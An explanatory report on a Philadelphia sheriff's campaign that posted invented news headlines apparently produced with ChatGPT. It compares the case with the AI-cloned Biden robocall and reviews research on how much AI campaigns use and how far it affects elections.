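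## What harm did it do, and what does it show about AI in elections?

There is no evidence that the headlines changed a vote or misled any voter. Nobody knows how many people saw them, and Bilal had won re-election three months before The Inquirer exposed them. The most likely harm is to public trust, which is hard to measure. The case shows more clearly how easily a small campaign can publish invented coverage, and why tools that detect AI writing are the wrong way to catch it.

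### The experts' warnings

The Philadelphia Inquirer asked three specialists about the list before the campaign mentioned ChatGPT. Peter Loge, who heads a George Washington University project on ethical political communication, feared that invented headlines could make people trust officials and the press even less, and that voters might eventually "just assume everything is a lie". Matthew Jordan, a professor of media studies at Penn State, said that a constant stream of falsehoods tires people until they don't know what to believe. He thought the tactic suited a public that mostly scrolls on phones and has stopped checking. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, said it was no surprise that the headlines seemed real, because misinformation has to be plausible to work.

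Brett Mandel, the fired finance chief who had sued the sheriff's office, told Dale and Swenson that he had "grave concerns" about the effect on voters and trust. He was not a neutral witness, but his worry was much the same as Loge's.

All four described what such headlines could do, but none pointed to a voter who had believed one. Their warnings also apply to fabricated news in general. The Inquirer compared the list to the fake Time magazine covers that Donald Trump hung at several of his golf clubs years before ChatGPT existed.

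There is little evidence of how many people saw the page, but KYW Newsradio thought the site was unlikely to be getting much traffic after the November election. The list may have been online before the vote, but Bilal won easily, and people who visit a candidate's website are often already supporters. Far more people probably learned from the news that the headlines were false than saw them on the site, so the most visible damage was to Bilal's own reputation.

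### The Biden robocall

The Inquirer's article appeared two weeks after the best-known AI incident of the 2024 election. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to stay away from the polls and "save" their votes for November. About 10,000 people got the call, according to News21. A CNN estimate quoted by the Abundance Institute (2024) was 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a street magician to make the audio with an AI voice tool. Kramer said he wanted to encourage Congress to regulate AI by showing how it could spread disinformation.

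Both cases involved a consultant and an AI tool, but the robocall went directly to voters and told them in a cloned voice not to vote, while Bilal's page praised the candidate in text and reached only people who visited it. The robocall was also discovered almost immediately. It gave out the phone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, who learned of it that evening when she returned a missed call. Bilal's list may have been public for months before anyone questioned it.

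The official responses also differed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer in May 2024 and said it was its first involving generative AI, according to Fortune (2024). It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the company it accused of transmitting the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) confirmed Kramer's penalty in September under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a 2009 law, so the agency didn't need a new law on AI. Bilal's campaign is not known to have faced any comparable action.

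The penalties against Kramer have had less effect than their size suggests. A jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Five months later, in a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. Kramer had not appeared in court. He has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, the Associated Press reported.

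Nobody has shown that the robocall changed the result either. New Hampshire's secretary of state told a Senate committee that turnout had broken records, which made any effect hard to assess.

### Did anyone count the Philadelphia case?

The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, tracked American news coverage of AI and elections from 21 January 2024. Its first update, in May, described the robocall and three other incidents but not Bilal's headlines. Its final report, *Part V*, drew on about 46,000 articles and listed 19 incidents, 11 of which involved generative AI. That list also left out Bilal's headlines, which would have been only the fourth case on it of a politician or campaign sharing AI-generated content.

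Dale and Swenson's report matches the tracker's search terms, since it includes "misinformation", "generative AI" and "democracy", one from each of the three required lists. The likelier reason for the omission is that the institute was looking for prominent incidents in the 2024 national election, and Bilal had won a city office in 2023. The omission is weak evidence that the case was trivial, and it shows how a national count can miss local incidents.

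The institute also concluded that fact-checkers had responded to every incident involving generative AI. That result was likely because the institute found the incidents through news coverage, so its data could not have included a fabricated list that no journalist noticed.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats, included the Philadelphia case in *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited what the tools can do rather than attacking the AI systems themselves, and most required little technical skill. The most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion.

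The researchers cite Bilal's campaign as an example of a less common but emerging trend of candidates or their supporters using AI, without disclosing it, to build a positive image. Their other example is an Argentine presidential campaign that portrayed its candidate as a soldier in battle. Bilal's headlines were probably more deceptive because most of them looked believable, while few voters would mistake a propaganda picture for a news photograph.

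Marchal and colleagues say that the lack of disclosure in such cases risks misleading people. This concern applies better to an altered portrait than to an invented news story. Even with a note saying "written with AI", Bilal's page would still have credited NBC10 with twelve stories that the station never ran.

### Does the case count as misuse?

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI for actions that may cause harm. They exclude accidents and cases where a system's own faults, such as hallucination, cause harm "without a discernible actor involved". If the consultant asked ChatGPT to invent news coverage for publication, the case clearly fits this definition.

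The case is harder to classify if the consultant asked for real stories and ChatGPT made them up. The exclusion does not strictly apply, because the consultant and the campaign are discernible actors. But if an identifiable user is enough to make a case misuse, then the two Manhattan lawyers who relied on invented precedents also misused AI, and the definition no longer separates misuse from carelessness.

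The campaign's deliberate decision to put the list back online is the best argument for calling the case misuse, but the paper does not mention it. The paper says that consultants used AI "to fabricate positive news stories", which goes further than the campaign's account that one consultant used a chatbot and it generated fake articles. The researchers acknowledge that they sometimes had to make an educated guess about intent from press reports.

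### Were the fears about AI and elections exaggerated?

The Philadelphia case came in a year when commentators had predicted a "disinformation nightmare", according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. The technology critic Aza Raskin had said 2024 would be "the last human election". By December, PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* was explaining why these predictions had not come true.

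Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest case that fears about AI in elections were overblown, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that producing more false content achieves little unless it also reaches people and persuades them. Voters have limited attention, and most get their news from a few sources they trust. Persuasion is difficult even for well-funded campaigns. The essay cites a review of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

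The essay also cites Meta's report that less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections was AI-generated. The News Literacy Project found that about 6% of the false claims it tracked about the US election involved AI. Much of the deceptive AI content would also have been cheap to make without AI.

Most of this applies to Bilal's page. It probably had few visitors, and a person could have typed 31 false headlines in an afternoon. But Simon and Altay mainly discuss people who already want to mislead, for whom AI is one tool among many. If ChatGPT invented the headlines in response to an honest request, it created a deception that nobody intended. It may also have supplied the names of trusted broadcasters without being asked. Simon and Altay say that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but a headline falsely credited to NBC10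 benefits from the trust people already have in the station.

Other researchers think there is too little evidence to be reassured. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* argues that the extent of AI's influence is unclear because comprehensive data is lacking. Daniel Schiff, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. *Don't Panic (Yet)* itself claims only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, and allows for subtler ones.

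The evidence from 2024 is also becoming dated. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe that year but warn against mistaking this for stability. Campaigns and their allies have since made AI a routine part of advertising. For the 2026 election cycle, the Wesleyan Media Project counted about $80 million spent on broadcast advertisements that used AI.

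### Are local races more exposed?

Simon and Altay's essay concerns national elections, where voters hear about the candidates from many sources. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told News21 that she worried more about smaller races, where voters may know less about the candidates and local news coverage is shrinking. Swenson, Merica and Burke, in *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*, add that local campaigns have less money and fewer staff to counter a fake. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate.

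The usual example of AI hurting a candidate is Adrian Perkins, who lost re-election as mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2022. A rival political group ran a television advertisement that used AI to put his face on an actor playing a scolded schoolboy. The advertisement was labelled, but Perkins said it resonated with voters, according to The Alpena News' *AI high risk, high reward for low-profile campaigns* (2024). The main evidence that it contributed to his defeat is his own belief that it did, and losing candidates may misjudge why they lost.

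Bilal's headlines attacked nobody, and there is no sign that they affected the election result. *The great debate*, a Philadelphia essay from Love Now Media, cites her alongside Perkins as an example of AI harming candidates and affecting local results, but her case does not support that claim.

The case lends some support to the broader argument about local news. Few voters follow a sheriff's office closely, so a list of apparent news coverage could shape what they think of an incumbent's record. Philadelphia had the unusual advantage of several working newsrooms and a newspaper that was already investigating the sheriff, yet nobody is known to have questioned the list until three months after the election. In a county without a daily newspaper, a reporter might never notice a similar page.

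### How much AI do campaigns use?

Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington published a much larger study in November 2026. They collected material from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check text from campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and an OpenAI model to check images. The tools labelled 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-generated.

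The text figure is more reliable than the image figure, because independent tests have found that Pangram seldom flags human writing. The researchers tested the image model on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated. It wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real pictures, or 5.2% of the whole sample. If it wrongly flagged real campaign images at the same rate, those errors alone could account for the entire 6.1%.

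AI content rose over the period but stayed low. The increase was statistically significant between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures, and between 2023 and 2024 in mayoral races. On a scale from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content), the 1,535 candidates with scores for both channels averaged 0.047 for websites and 0.057 for X.

Incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers on AI use, a relative difference of about 20%. Bilal was an incumbent, but the study did not include sheriffs.

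Campaigns almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure on one website and none in a sample of 505 X posts whose images the model had flagged, though some of those images were probably real. Campaigns have a reason not to disclose it, because in an experiment the study cites, voters who saw an AI disclosure rated candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy.

The paper's abstract says candidates in states with AI laws did not produce measurably less AI content, while its introduction says they produced modestly less in federal races. The results support both statements. Across all offices, the estimated difference was −0.018 on a transformed version of the scale (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), which is consistent with no effect. For federal candidates alone, it was −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.005). There was no detectable difference for state or municipal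 candidates, but the municipal group had only 144 people.

The federal result is weak evidence that the laws work. It is barely statistically significant and is one of several comparisons, so it is more likely to be due to chance. The researchers caution that it does not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Most of the laws also cover only deceptive content, while the study counted all AI content, including harmless uses.

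### Why an AI detector would not have settled the matter

The Washington study would probably have missed Bilal's page even if it had included sheriffs. The researchers collected home pages, "about" pages and policy pages, so they might not have collected a separate list of accomplishments. They also excluded text samples shorter than 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a single headline would have been far too short. Pangram works best on more than 100 words of complete sentences, and the list of 31 headlines was not ordinary prose.

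A better AI detector would not solve the main problem, because it estimates whether a machine wrote the words, not whether the story exists. It would pass a false headline that a person typed and could flag a genuine one, since newsrooms use AI too. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate that 9% of newspaper articles are AI-generated.

An archive search tests whether a story exists, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI invented the headline. The Inquirer established that the headlines were false before anyone had confirmed how the campaign produced them. Readers can start by putting a headline into a search engine, but old local stories are often hard to find online. A firmer answer usually has to come from the outlet itself, which must still be in business and have kept its archive.
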